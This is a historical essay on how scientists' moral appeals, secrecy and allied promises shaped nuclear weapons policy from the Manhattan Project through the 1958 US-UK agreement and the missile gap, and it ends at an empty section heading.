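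Several signers of Szilard's petition seem to have suffered for signing it. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, found lists in the project's files that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the dates when their employment ended. He infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. Few signers worked on weapons after the war, though some of the others did not want to. Groves looked for grounds to punish Szilard but found nothing he could use. As early as 4 July, he wrote to Frederick Lindemann, the Oxford physicist, for information about Szilard.

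### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, is usually described as the only scientist to leave the bomb project for reasons of conscience. He had also joined it partly for reasons of conscience. In an interview for the National Security Archive, he said he thought of the bomb in February 1939 and tried to put it out of his mind, because he believed a scientist should not work on such weapons. But he worried that German scientists might lack the same scruples, and came to believe that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using a bomb.

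In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing much of the fighting against Germany. Late that year, Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project. He asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Rotblat wondered for decades why others had stayed. The most common reason they gave him was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives and wanted to postpone the debate over its use until after the war, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat says these were the scientists with a social conscience, and that most of their colleagues were content to let somebody else decide how their work would be used.

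He had no chance to persuade his colleagues. Security officers had built up a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. They conceded that the file was worthless, but still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was going. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so that was the only reason his colleagues heard when he left in 1944, and the laboratory carried on without him. He first told the full story in print in 1985.

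Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown also thinks the story is too neat. Wellerstein (2012) reports in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* that Brown argues the project partly pushed Rotblat out. Groves worried that foreign scientists would take secrets home, the British wanted to simplify matters by removing non-British members of their team, and Rotblat had declined to become a British citizen. After the war, he also spent some years teaching nuclear physics to people he knew would join the British atomic programme. Replying to Wellerstein, the historian Stan Norris noted that about eight months passed between the dinner with Groves and the resignation, which makes the news about Germany the likelier trigger. These details make Rotblat a weaker example of someone acting on principle alone, though they don't show that he was insincere.

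### Civilian control

American scientists had more success once the bomb was public. Members of Franck's committee helped start the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. That autumn, scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and New York went to Washington to lobby against the May–Johnson bill, which the War Department had drafted and its backers hoped to pass quickly. The bill would have let serving officers sit on a powerful atomic energy commission and imposed heavy penalties for breaching secrecy. The scientists' local associations joined to form what became the Federation of American Scientists. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill with civilian commissioners, Truman came to support it, and Congress passed it as the Atomic Energy Act in the summer of 1946.

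The scientists could now discuss the question in newspapers, they had a draft law to criticise, and members of Congress wanted help understanding the subject. None of this had been true a year earlier. Allies, including officials in Truman's budget office, also contributed to the victory.

The victory was narrow, because the act kept severe secrecy rules and gave the armed services a formal channel to the commission. Civilian control determined who ran the bomb plants but did not tend to reduce what they made. The civilian commission produced the material for the huge arsenal of 1960. Scientists' later moral objections to the hydrogen bomb, including some from the commission's own advisers, did not stop its development.

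### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto, Pugwash and Pauling

The next wave of appeals followed Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test on 1 March 1954. Fallout from the 15-megaton explosion reached a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one of its crew died. People far from any battlefield now had a personal reason to worry about nuclear weapons.

On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a manifesto with eleven signatories, including Einstein, who had signed it shortly before his death, Rotblat, and Frédéric Joliot, who had refused Szilard's request for silence in 1939. The signatories warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, urged governments to settle disputes peacefully and called on scientists to meet. According to ISYP's *What is Pugwash?*, the Canadian philanthropist Cyrus Eaton offered to host the meeting in his birthplace, the village of Pugwash,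 Nova Scotia. Twenty-two scientists from both sides of the Cold War met there in July 1957, and the Pugwash conferences grew out of that meeting.

Pugwash worked through private discussion rather than public petition. Rethinking Security's *Pugwash dialogue across divides* (2025) explains that participants attended as individuals, mostly off the record, and could carry what they heard to senior officials in their own governments. An American who wanted to influence Moscow could try to convince a Soviet physicist whom a minister listened to. Participants didn't have to defend an official position, so they could try out ideas that their governments might later disown.

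It is hard to say how much the Pugwash conferences achieved, because much of the praise comes from participants. British Pugwash (2025) states that many people credit the conferences with laying the foundations of the test ban, the non-proliferation treaty and several other treaties. A 1972 Soviet assessment, quoted in slides hosted by the ICTP, contains a similar list, but it comes from the papers of Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group.

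The political scientist Matthew Evangelista offers stronger evidence in his book *Unarmed Forces*. According to a review in Physics Today, he makes a powerful case that scientists' contacts influenced both governments, although officials on both sides tended to dismiss the scientists as amateurs. His best example is missile defence. In the 1960s Soviet officials thought it obvious that defending a country against missiles was good. American scientists argued at Pugwash and other meetings that each side would simply build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. Some Soviet colleagues took up the argument at home, and in 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting such defences. The governments also wanted to save money, so the scientists cannot take all the credit, but in this case at least their argument can be traced from a conference to a government.

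The test ban is a less clear success. In 1962 scientists at a Pugwash meeting proposed sealed "black boxes", automatic seismic stations that could monitor underground tests with fewer inspectors. Governments discussed the idea, but the 1963 treaty left out underground tests, so the boxes were unnecessary. Any help Pugwash gave with that treaty came from keeping people talking.

In January 1958 Linus Pauling, an American chemist and Nobel laureate, gave the United Nations a petition for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests, signed by more than 9,000 scientists from dozens of countries. A Senate subcommittee later summoned him and demanded the names of the people who had helped to collect signatures, which he refused to give. His petition had three advantages over Szilard's. It was public from the start, it asked for something governments were already discussing, and it came when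 parents were worried about fallout in milk. In slides for Pugwash (2025), von Hippel gives the 1963 test ban as his first example of politicians listening to scientists when the public is engaged. The petition probably added to that engagement, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the fallout itself.

### The Göttingen declaration

On 12 April 1957 eighteen West German nuclear scientists issued a declaration that combined an appeal with a pledge. Their government wanted tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons for its new army, and Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had just played down how dangerous they were. Hahn and Strassmann, who had found the evidence of fission in 1938, signed the declaration, as did Heisenberg and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, its main author.

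In the University of Göttingen's translation, *The Manifesto*, the scientists explained that a tactical bomb had about the same effect as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. They accepted that fear of the hydrogen bomb was helping to keep the peace for now, but thought a small country like West Germany would do best to give up nuclear weapons voluntarily. They said none of them would be willing to help make, test or use such weapons, though they wanted to continue working on peaceful nuclear energy.

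A refusal by these eighteen would have been more of an obstacle than Rotblat's, because they included many of the country's leading nuclear physicists and a new programme would have had trouble replacing them all. But West Germany had no bomb programme for them to refuse to join. It had promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and the United States was to supply the army's warheads. The signers therefore gave up little at the time by making the pledge, and no government ever asked them to break it.

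The appeal did not stop the immediate plan. Adenauer won an outright majority in September 1957, and in March 1958 parliament voted to equip the army with systems that could deliver American nuclear weapons. University of Göttingen's *The “Göttingen Manifesto”* links the appeal to a national protest movement in 1958. The German Physical Society's *Physik und Verantwortung* (2007) goes further and says the debate contributed substantially to the government dropping its plan and to Germany not becoming a nuclear power. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 1958 vote, and it leaves out the wishes of Germany's allies and Charles de Gaulle's decision that year to end secret talks on joint nuclear work with West Germany and Italy.

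Lorenz (2011), in *Protest of the physicists*, finds that the declaration got wide attention and gave later protest movements something to refer to, but that moral responsibility was only one of its motives, alongside concerns about the politics of science and the public image of nuclear physics. All eighteen signatories gained in reputation. As famous professors protesting openly during an election campaign, they were in a much safer position than junior chemists who signed a secret petition at an army project.

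### Rotblat's oath

Rotblat returned to the idea of a personal pledge when he and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. In his lecture he repeated an appeal by Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, for scientists everywhere to stop developing nuclear weapons. He also suggested an oath for scientists similar to the Hippocratic oath. In a 1999 editorial in *Science* he recommended a pledge written by American students, whose signers promise not to use their education for any purpose intended to harm people or the environment.

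There is little evidence that such oaths have kept anybody from weapons work. A doctor who breaks professional rules can lose the licence to practise, but a physicist does not need a licence. The people most willing to sign are also probably those least likely to take a weapons job. A general promise to do no harm leaves the signer to judge what causes harm. Rotblat could have sworn it sincerely in 1944 and gone to Los Alamos anyway, since he believed a bomb would deter Hitler. In his account, he admitted that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if the same situation arose again.

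An oath might still help someone who already has doubts by giving them a reason to refuse, one that their colleagues recognise. This would work only if the oath were specific, as the Göttingen pledge was, and enough people in the same laboratory had signed it.

### The case for a nuclear taboo

Some scholars think moral pressure worked mainly by gradually changing what leaders and the public would tolerate. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald made the best-known argument of this kind in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). She uses "taboo" to mean a moral norm that makes using nuclear weapons close to unthinkable, as distinct from fear of retaliation.

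Fear of retaliation explains why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union, but it explains much less about American restraint against countries without nuclear weapons. Tannenwald therefore compared Japan in 1945 with the wars in Korea and Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991. In 1945 leaders barely discussed whether to use the bomb. In Korea they held back partly for military reasons, such as a shortage of good targets and a wish to save bombs for a war in Europe, but they also worried that using the bomb would cause outrage among allies and in Asia. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo on atomic weapons, which suggests that they felt constrained by it. By 1991, she argues, senior officials hardly treated nuclear use against Iraq as a real option.

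On her account, antinuclear movements and non-nuclear states did much to build the norm, so Pauling and the Pugwash scientists contributed indirectly. Horror at what happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki probably did more. This is a problem for the Franck Report's argument. According to FAS (1994), Oppenheimer and many other scientists thought the public would understand the bomb well enough to avoid a later nuclear war only if it was used on Japan. Von Hippel and Yoshida, who favoured a demonstration, concede that one might not have created as strong a taboo.

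Other scholars accept the pattern but describe it more cautiously. T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), calls it a tradition, which leaders keep up largely because breaking it would hurt their country's reputation and set a bad precedent. The evidence does not clearly distinguish the two views. A president who holds back because allies would be appalled is acting out of self-interest, but the allies would be appalled only because they object morally. NATO planned for decades to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing a conventional war in Europe, which counts against the strongest version of the taboo.

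### Survey experiments and the replies

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to read an invented news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a site in Syria, and to choose between a conventional and a nuclear strike that would kill about the same number of civilians. The survey randomly varied the chance of success. About 19 percent of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both strikes had a 90 percent chance, and about half did when the conventional strike's chance was 45 percent. Most people disliked using nuclear weapons for no military gain, but many dropped the objection when the gain was large. This is hard to reconcile with a taboo, which should hold even when breaking it is useful.

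Sagan and Valentino went further in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), a survey whose scenario imitated the choice of 1945. In it, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and the United States invades. Respondents could continue the ground war, at an expected cost of 20,000 American soldiers' lives, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender. About 56 percent preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and 48 percent still did when it would kill two million. In another version, the alternative to the ground war was a conventional air raid that would also kill 100,000, and 67 percent preferred the raid. For the same number of deaths, support was about eleven percentage points lower when the attack was nuclear, so respondents had a modest aversion to nuclear weapons as such.

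Defenders of the taboo reply that the public does not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Tannenwald says the norm exists mainly among leaders and in institutions. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly examined records of 26 war games that American officials and experts played between 1958 and 1972. He found the players reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against opponents who had none. The players were closer to the real decision than survey respondents are, but they also knew their choices were hypothetical. Reluctance can also have practical as well as moral reasons.

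The answers also depend on how researchers ask the question. In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran survey with changes and found that people objected more to killing civilians when the questions prompted them to think about law and ethics. In a real crisis, a president would hear some advisers raise law and ethics and others talk about the 20,000 soldiers, and we can't tell from the surveys which would count for more.

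## Trust between allies: Britain, the United States and Canada

Moral appeals seldom bound a government, but governments also made promises to each other about the bomb. Britain, the United States and Canada had an unusually good chance of keeping theirs, because they were fighting the same enemies, many of their scientists were friends, and none of them seriously feared an attack by another. Yet their nuclear cooperation broke down twice between 1941 and 1958, and the second time it took more than a decade to recover. *Crucial?* (Lee, 2022) describes a relationship that alternated between trust and suspicion as military needs and political convenience changed. The allies may have trusted each other too little, or trust may have mattered less than what each had to offer at the time.

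### Britain's lead, and how it lost it

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that about a kilogram of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. Most physicists had assumed it would take tons. The true figure was tens of kilograms, which a determined government could still hope to produce. A British committee code-named MAUD spent the next year checking the idea. In July 1941 it reported that a bomb was feasible, though very costly, and might be ready in as little as two years.

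The American programme was small and slow by comparison. According to Ord, its scientists had not considered a uranium bomb that used fast neutrons until the British told them about it. (With slow neutrons, the heat of the reaction would push the uranium apart before much of it had split.) Lyman Briggs, who ran the programme, filed the MAUD report away without showing it to his scientists. In August 1941 the physicist Mark Oliphant flew from Britain to find out why nobody had replied to the report. He told Ernest Lawrence about the British results, and the two of them pressed the case in Washington.

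On 11 October Roosevelt suggested to Churchill that the two countries coordinate their work or even run it jointly. Churchill did not answer until December, and then offered only general goodwill. British officials doubted that the Americans could keep secrets, although a Soviet spy had already obtained the MAUD report in London. They also worried that the United States might withdraw from Europe after the war and leave Britain to face the Soviet Union alone. The two programmes continued to exchange information but stayed separate.

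This was a bad mistake, because the British lead lasted only a few more months. After Pearl Harbor the Americans had almost unlimited money. In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, warned Churchill that its pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain would soon have little to contribute to a merger. By then the Americans were less interested in merging.

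That December, James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the American project's senior administrators, argued for cutting the British off. Wellerstein (2012), in *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project*, reproduces his letter to Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research. Conant thought the only reason for allies to share military secrets was to help win the current war. Britain was not producing fissile material, so teaching it how would not help. He also considered that Canada might retaliate by withholding heavy water, which would be a nuisance, or uranium ore, which would be more serious until the Americans were sure of their own supplies. He concluded that the United States could manage and that the British had no grounds to call the cutoff unfair.

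The same month, Bush (1942), in *Present Status and Future Program*, asked for clear instructions on dealing with the British. Roosevelt approved a rule that they should receive only information they could use during the war. From early 1943 the Americans withheld information on heavy water production, plutonium, bomb design and even fast neutrons. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in June 1942 to share everything, but the International Churchill Society (2013) points out that they did not write this down, so American officials could be ignorant of the promise or pretend to be.

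Britain responded by no longer sending scientists, and the Americans then stopped sharing anything. In a telegram in the U.S. State Department's *Hopkins Papers*, Churchill complained that the American War Department still wanted news of British experiments while refusing any information about its own. British officials also estimated what they would need to build a bomb alone. An enrichment plant might cost £50 million, and the whole project would need about 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel. It would probably finish too late to affect the war in Europe. They advised seeking American cooperation again before going ahead alone.

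### The Quebec Agreement

American officials suspected the British of wanting a profitable nuclear industry after the war, partly because Wallace Akers, the director of the British project, came from the chemical company ICI. On 25 May 1943 Churchill's adviser Lord Cherwell (Frederick Lindemann) frankly told Bush in Washington that Britain's real interest was in having nuclear weapons after the war. That aim hardly met Conant's test of helping to win the current war.

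Roosevelt promised Churchill full cooperation anyway. According to an editorial note to Bush's record, *Hopkins–Bush–Cherwell meeting, 3:30 p.m* (1943), the president apparently learned what Cherwell had said only a month later, from Bush. Roosevelt did not tell Bush about his promise then, so Bush kept following the old policy. The British had to press for two more months to get a written agreement.

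Roosevelt and Churchill signed the agreement in Quebec on 19 August 1943. Their stated reasons were that pooling their scientists and resources would speed up the work and that building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would be wasteful. The terms in the table come from Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943).

| Clause | What the two leaders agreed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither country will use the bomb against the other | Neither did |
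| 2 | Neither will use it against anyone else without the other's consent | Britain consented to its use on Japan on 4 July 1945; the clause lapsed in 1948 |
| 3 | Neither will give information to others without the other's consent | It clashed with a promise that Britain had made to French scientists |
| 4 | The president will decide what commercial benefits Britain may have after the war | It lapsed with the agreement in 1948 |
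| 5 | A Combined Policy Committee will oversee the work; scientists in the same field will exchange information fully, but special arrangements will govern large plants | Groves used the special arrangements to limit what the British saw |

The second clause gave Britain a veto over an American weapon, which was far more than its share of the work could have earned. Stimson was uneasy about the veto because he thought Congress would never have accepted it. Roosevelt seems to have settled such points with little advice. In Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, Bush recalls advising only on wartime exchange and not knowing what advice the president had received on the rest.

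In the fourth clause, Churchill formally gave up any British interest in the commercial side of atomic energy beyond what the president considered fair. The British saw this as a concession they had to make to get the knowledge they would need for a bomb of their own.

The fifth clause mattered most from day to day, and it was less generous than it looked. Replying to Wellerstein, Groves's biographer Robert Norris explains that its distinction between research and large plants was just what Groves needed, because the plants were where scientific theory was used to make fissile material. British scientists worked at Los Alamos and learned much about plutonium there, but the Americans kept them almost entirely out of Hanford, the site of the plutonium reactors.

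Churchill sent Canada's prime minister, Mackenzie King, a copy of the agreement on the day it was signed (Churchill Archives Centre, 1943). Canada did not sign it, but its munitions minister, C. D. Howe, joined three Americans and two Britons on the Combined Policy Committee. British and Canadian scientists in Montreal worked on reactors but had restricted access to American results.

How much the British contributed is still in dispute. Lee quotes the Manhattan Project's official history, which described their help as "in no sense vital" and their technical and engineering contribution as "practically nil". Few of the British at Los Alamos would have agreed, and Wellerstein credits them with major contributions to the weapon itself. To take part, Britain paused its own programme and joined the American one as what Zaidi and Dafoe call a "junior partner", which left it dependent on American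 goodwill after the war.

### A promise for after the war

Churchill tried to secure that goodwill at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, on 19 September 1944. He and Roosevelt initialled a short note, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). In it they rejected the international agreement that Niels Bohr had urged on them and said that they might use the bomb on Japan "after mature consideration". They also promised full collaboration on military and commercial uses after Japan's defeat, "unless and until terminated by joint agreement", so on paper neither country could leave on its own.

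Hardly anyone in Washington knew about the note, and Roosevelt died in April 1945. When the British brought it up that June, the Americans could not find their copy, and Stimson had to ask for another. Churchill sent him a photograph of the British copy (*Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*). The American copy turned up years later among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, apparently because someone had thought "Tube Alloys", the code name for the bomb project, referred to naval guns or boiler tubes.

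Bush had not seen the note, but he had gathered what Roosevelt had in mind. In a second memorandum to Conant, available on Atomic Archive, he wrote that the president seemed to think he and Churchill could keep the subject to themselves and so control the peace of the world. Bush feared that this would drive the Soviet Union to work hard in secret and might lead to a clash in perhaps twenty years. On this view, closer cooperation between the two allies might make them look more threatening to other countries. Bush preferred open scientific exchange among all countries.

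### How the exchange ended

In November 1945 Truman, King and Clement Attlee, Churchill's successor, signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. They soon found that they had meant different things by it. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, an internal history by Arneson, a State Department official, describes the quarrel. Britain asked for help building reactors to make plutonium. Attlee argued that Britain had voluntarily given up its own work during the war and was entitled to the results. He also complained that the Americans cooperated much more readily over uranium, which benefited them, than over information, which benefited Britain.

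Truman answered that "full and effective cooperation" covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him he was promising to help build a plutonium plant. A longer memorandum that Groves and Anderson signed at the same time supported his reading, since it limited full cooperation to basic research. American officials also disliked the idea of plutonium reactors in a country as exposed to attack as Britain. The United Nations Charter required members to register their agreements, and the officials feared that publishing a new nuclear pact would upset the negotiations on international control. The talks in the Combined Policy Committee stopped in April 1946.

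Congress then wrote the refusal into law with the McMahon Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. This was the same Atomic Energy Act that American scientists had welcomed as a victory for civilian control. It put almost everything about nuclear weapons and fissile material into a category called restricted data, which officials could not share with other countries, including allies. British scientists still working in the United States lost access even to papers they had written themselves.

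Hardly anyone in Congress knew that the bill would break a promise. Roosevelt had made the Quebec Agreement on his own authority and kept it secret, whereas a treaty would have needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. The official British treaty record, UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943), lists two signatures and no ratification, and the British government published the text only in 1954. The agreement therefore depended on Roosevelt and Churchill, and by August 1945 neither was in office. The officials who knew of it had little reason to warn Congress, since they had been resisting the British requests.

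Churchill later claimed that Senator McMahon had told him there would have been no McMahon Act if the senator had seen the Quebec Agreement. This may overstate the difference it would have made. Truman's administration had refused to share plant designs more than three months before the Act passed, and Canada's discovery of a Soviet spy ring, which included a British physicist at the Montreal laboratory, had made sharing politically dangerous. If the agreement had been public, somebody would at least have had to argue for breaking it. When the congressional committee on atomic energy finally heard about it in May 1947, its members were furious that Britain had a veto over the American bomb and pressed Truman to get rid of it.

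### The uranium bargain of 1948

The Americans resumed talks because they needed uranium ore. Since July 1946 the United States and Britain had divided new supplies equally, mostly ore from the Belgian Congo that they bought through a joint trust. Britain's programme had barely begun, so its share was piling up unused while American plants ran short. Arneson lists five American aims for the new talks of November 1947. One was to tidy up the wartime agreements, and the other four concerned getting uranium or limiting Britain's stockpile.

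On 7 January 1948 the partners agreed on a *modus vivendi*, a working arrangement short of a treaty. The Americans got most of the available ore, and the Quebec Agreement lapsed along with the British veto. Britain got an exchange of information in nine areas, within the narrow limits set by American law.

They recorded the arrangement in the minutes of the Combined Policy Committee. The British had proposed doing the same in April 1946, but the Americans had refused, saying they would still have to report the agreement to the United Nations. The negotiations on international control had since collapsed, so there was less for such an agreement to disrupt. But the Americans also seem to have worried much less about the legal objection once they wanted something themselves.

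Even this modest arrangement produced suspicion. Later in 1948 Lewis Strauss, a member of the American Atomic Energy Commission, "discovered" that Britain was developing weapons and building its reactors to produce plutonium. Bush replied in *British Plutonium Production* that the British had kept to the January terms.

### Britain's bomb and the 1958 agreement

British ministers decided in January 1947 to make a bomb. They resented the McMahon Act, which had just taken effect, but the Act can't have been their main reason. Cherwell had told Bush in 1943 that Britain wanted nuclear weapons, and the government had announced its plutonium reactors before the Act passed. Status also mattered a great deal. Lee quotes the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, who insisted after a conversation with his American counterpart in October 1946 that Britain must have a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on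 top of it". He did not want any later foreign secretary to be spoken to as he had been.

The American refusal mainly delayed the British bomb and made it more expensive. Scientists who had returned from Los Alamos knew a lot about weapon design, but they still had things to learn, such as how to work plutonium metal. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952. In 1955 it had ten, while the United States had more than 2,400 warheads.

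The two governments had discussed a much closer partnership in 1949, but the talks failed after British police arrested Klaus Fuchs in February 1950. Fuchs had gone to Los Alamos with the British mission and passed the laboratory's secrets to the Soviet Union. Wellerstein says this proved Conant exactly right about the risk to secrecy. But excluding the British might not have kept the secrets safe, because Americans at Los Alamos were spying as well. The partnership also faced public opposition in the United States. In a poll of September 1949, months before Fuchs's arrest, 72 percent of Americans opposed sharing atomic secrets with England.

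Congress loosened the law slightly in 1954. The larger change came after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The launch suggested that Soviet missiles would soon be able to reach American cities, and American leaders began to value their allies' potential contributions more. Later that month Eisenhower promised Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, to ask Congress to change the law. Britain tested its first true hydrogen bomb in November and a better one in April 1958.

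Congress amended the McMahon Act in the summer of 1958, and Britain and the United States signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July. It let them exchange weapon designs, nuclear materials and technology. Under the amended law, an ally could receive the most sensitive design information only if it had already made substantial progress on nuclear weapons, and Britain was the one ally that had. Britain then based its main hydrogen bomb on an American design. It later traded several tonnes of plutonium for American enriched uranium and tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the power of bombs.

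Much of this fits the view that cooperation followed what each side had to offer. Britain and the United States were each reluctant to cooperate when ahead, and the exchange revived when the Americans needed uranium and again when they needed stronger allies. Conant said openly that the Americans should decide on this basis. But Churchill's standing with Roosevelt explains the Quebec Agreement better than bargaining power does, because Britain got the agreement at one of its weakest moments. The Americans wanted a few British scientists, especially James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, but they could probably have had them without offering a veto.

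That kind of trust was limited because other people did not share it. Conant, Groves and Congress never thought that Britain would attack the United States, but they doubted its discretion, suspected its motives and had not themselves promised it anything. By 1958 Britain had more to offer than in 1946, but it also had a better kind of promise, because Congress had changed the law in public and knew about the agreement. The agreement has outlasted every government that signed it.

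### France and Canada

French physicists had as good a claim to inclusion as anyone. Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, Joliot's collaborators in 1939, escaped to Britain in 1940 with most of the world's heavy water and then worked for the British project. Britain promised Halban that it would share nuclear information with France after the war in return for the use of French reactor patents. The Americans learned of this in 1944 and objected that the promise broke the third clause of the Quebec Agreement. Anderson wanted to offer France a place in the project later on. Churchill refused, and Britain broke its promise to France to keep its agreement with the United States.

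French scientists from the Montreal laboratory took home what they had learned there, and France tested its own bomb in February 1960. Exclusion had slowed France down but not stopped it, and had left French leaders with a grievance. They also had other reasons to want a bomb, including the loss of great-power status and doubts about American protection after the Suez crisis of 1956.

The French case also suggests that bargaining does not explain everything. After 1960 France had also made substantial progress on nuclear weapons, but the United States did not offer it anything like the British agreement. American officials distrusted de Gaulle, thought French security was poor, and were by then increasingly anxious to stop the bomb from spreading.

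Canada had uranium, heavy water and some of the best reactor scientists in the world. In September 1945 its first reactor, at Chalk River in Ontario, became the first to run outside the United States. Canada probably could have made a bomb sooner than France did. But in December 1945 Howe told the Canadian parliament that the government did not intend to make one. Later governments kept to this, although Canadian forces carried American warheads for some years from 1963.

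Canada, which chose not to build a bomb, differed from Britain and France mainly in what it wanted. It had no empire or great-power status to defend, its location meant it could count on American protection, and it was more interested in selling uranium and developing reactors. Taking part in the wartime project does not explain Canada's choice, since Britain also took part and went on to build a bomb. France's decision to build one can't be explained by its being shut out, because the McMahon Act shut out Canada too.

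## Secrecy and the belief in a race

Congress cut Britain and Canada off from American nuclear information in 1946 because it believed that the United States had a secret that would keep it ahead of the Soviet Union for years. During the war, American officials had feared that Germany might be ahead of them. Both judgments were wrong. Secrecy made them harder to correct, and fear of a rival was in turn the main argument for secrecy.

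### The German programme

Szilard had good reasons to fear a German bomb in 1939. German chemists had discovered fission, Heisenberg was one of the world's best physicists, and the German war office had started a secret uranium project that spring. In 1940 Germany captured the world's main heavy water plant, in Norway. The Allies knew little about the German project's progress after that. In *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (February 1944), Szilard still presumed that the United States had lost its early lead, and he blamed administrators for holding the scientists back.

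In fact, Germany had declined to race. In June 1942 its physicists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take three or four years, too late to affect the war he was planning for. It would also have taken materials and workers that the arms factories wanted. The project continued as a small, fairly weak effort to build a reactor. Ord notes that the Germans mostly stacked uranium and moderator in layers. Szilard had worked out in July 1939 that lumps of uranium spaced in a lattice would work better. The Germans first tried a lattice in February 1945 and came close to a chain reaction a few weeks before Allied troops arrived, more than two years after the Chicago laboratory achieved one.

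The Allies could have tried harder to find this out. Ord is puzzled that they spied so little on the German project when they went to great trouble to sabotage the Norwegian plant. An American intelligence unit, the Alsos mission, went looking for German physicists and their papers only after the landings in France. In November 1944 it found documents in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had achieved.

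By then the American project was hard to stop. Ord puts its total cost up to August 1945 at $1.83 billion, 51 percent of which was spent in 1944. The war with Japan was still going on, and James Byrnes later told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for the money. The case for the bomb also no longer depended on Germany. In April 1945 Groves argued in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that the United States would be safer if it continued to lead in atomic weapons, and nothing learned about a rival could give someone who believed that a reason to stop.

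### The missile gap

The next imaginary race was over missiles. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a bomb to the United States in about half an hour. Sputnik followed in October, and in November the Gaither committee, which Eisenhower had asked to study civil defence, warned him of a dangerous Soviet lead.

American bombers were based at a limited number of known airfields. If enough missiles hit those airfields without warning, the United States might have little left to retaliate with, and the Soviet Union could attack or threaten to. In a 1960 estimate printed in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, analysts thought that two of the three Soviet missile programmes they considered possible would provide enough missiles for such a strike during 1961.

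| Date of estimate | Source | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | Air Force | 500 in 1960 |
| December 1957 | CIA | Up to 10 prototypes by mid-1959 at the latest, 100 a year after the first, 500 after two or three years |
| Early 1960 | CIA | 36 at the end of 1960, 100 by mid-1961 |
| May 1961 | CIA | 50–100 on launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | All agencies except the Air Force | 10–25 launchers |
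| September 1961 | Air Force | About 50 launchers in mid-1961 |
| Actual number | | 2 at the end of 1960, later 4 |

The December figures come from the CIA (1957), and the other early ones from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The sharp drop appears in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Outside its test range, the Soviet Union deployed its first type of ICBM on only four launchers, all at one site. The first American ICBM became operational in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet one, and the United States was never behind.

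The forecasters went wrong partly because they estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could produce, not how many Soviet leaders were likely to order. The defence secretary, Thomas Gates, did not explain this difference to Congress until January 1960. The first Soviet ICBM was powerful but cumbersome, and in about 1958 Soviet leaders seem to have decided to build very few and wait for a better one. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, hid this by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. According to the Arms Control Association, he told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. He could bluff only because his country was so closed, and the bluff worked against him by encouraging the United States to build more than a thousand ICBMs.

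Some analysts doubted the missile gap before satellite photographs settled the question in 1961. A small group of military and code-breaking specialists reported in April 1960 that the Soviet test range was the only operational ICBM site. British intelligence had much the same raw information as the Americans but came closer to the truth, which suggests that assumptions mattered as well as missing facts. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, consistently gave the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers.

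American secrecy helped the mistaken belief in a missile gap persist among the public. Eisenhower had photographs from U-2 spy planes that made him sceptical of the gap, but he could not publish them without admitting to illegal flights over Soviet territory. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the gap. Day's *Of myths and missiles* rejects the popular story that nobody had told Kennedy the truth. The Arms Control Association writes that Kennedy preferred the Air Force's figures to what administration officials told him.

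### Belfield's argument and the reply

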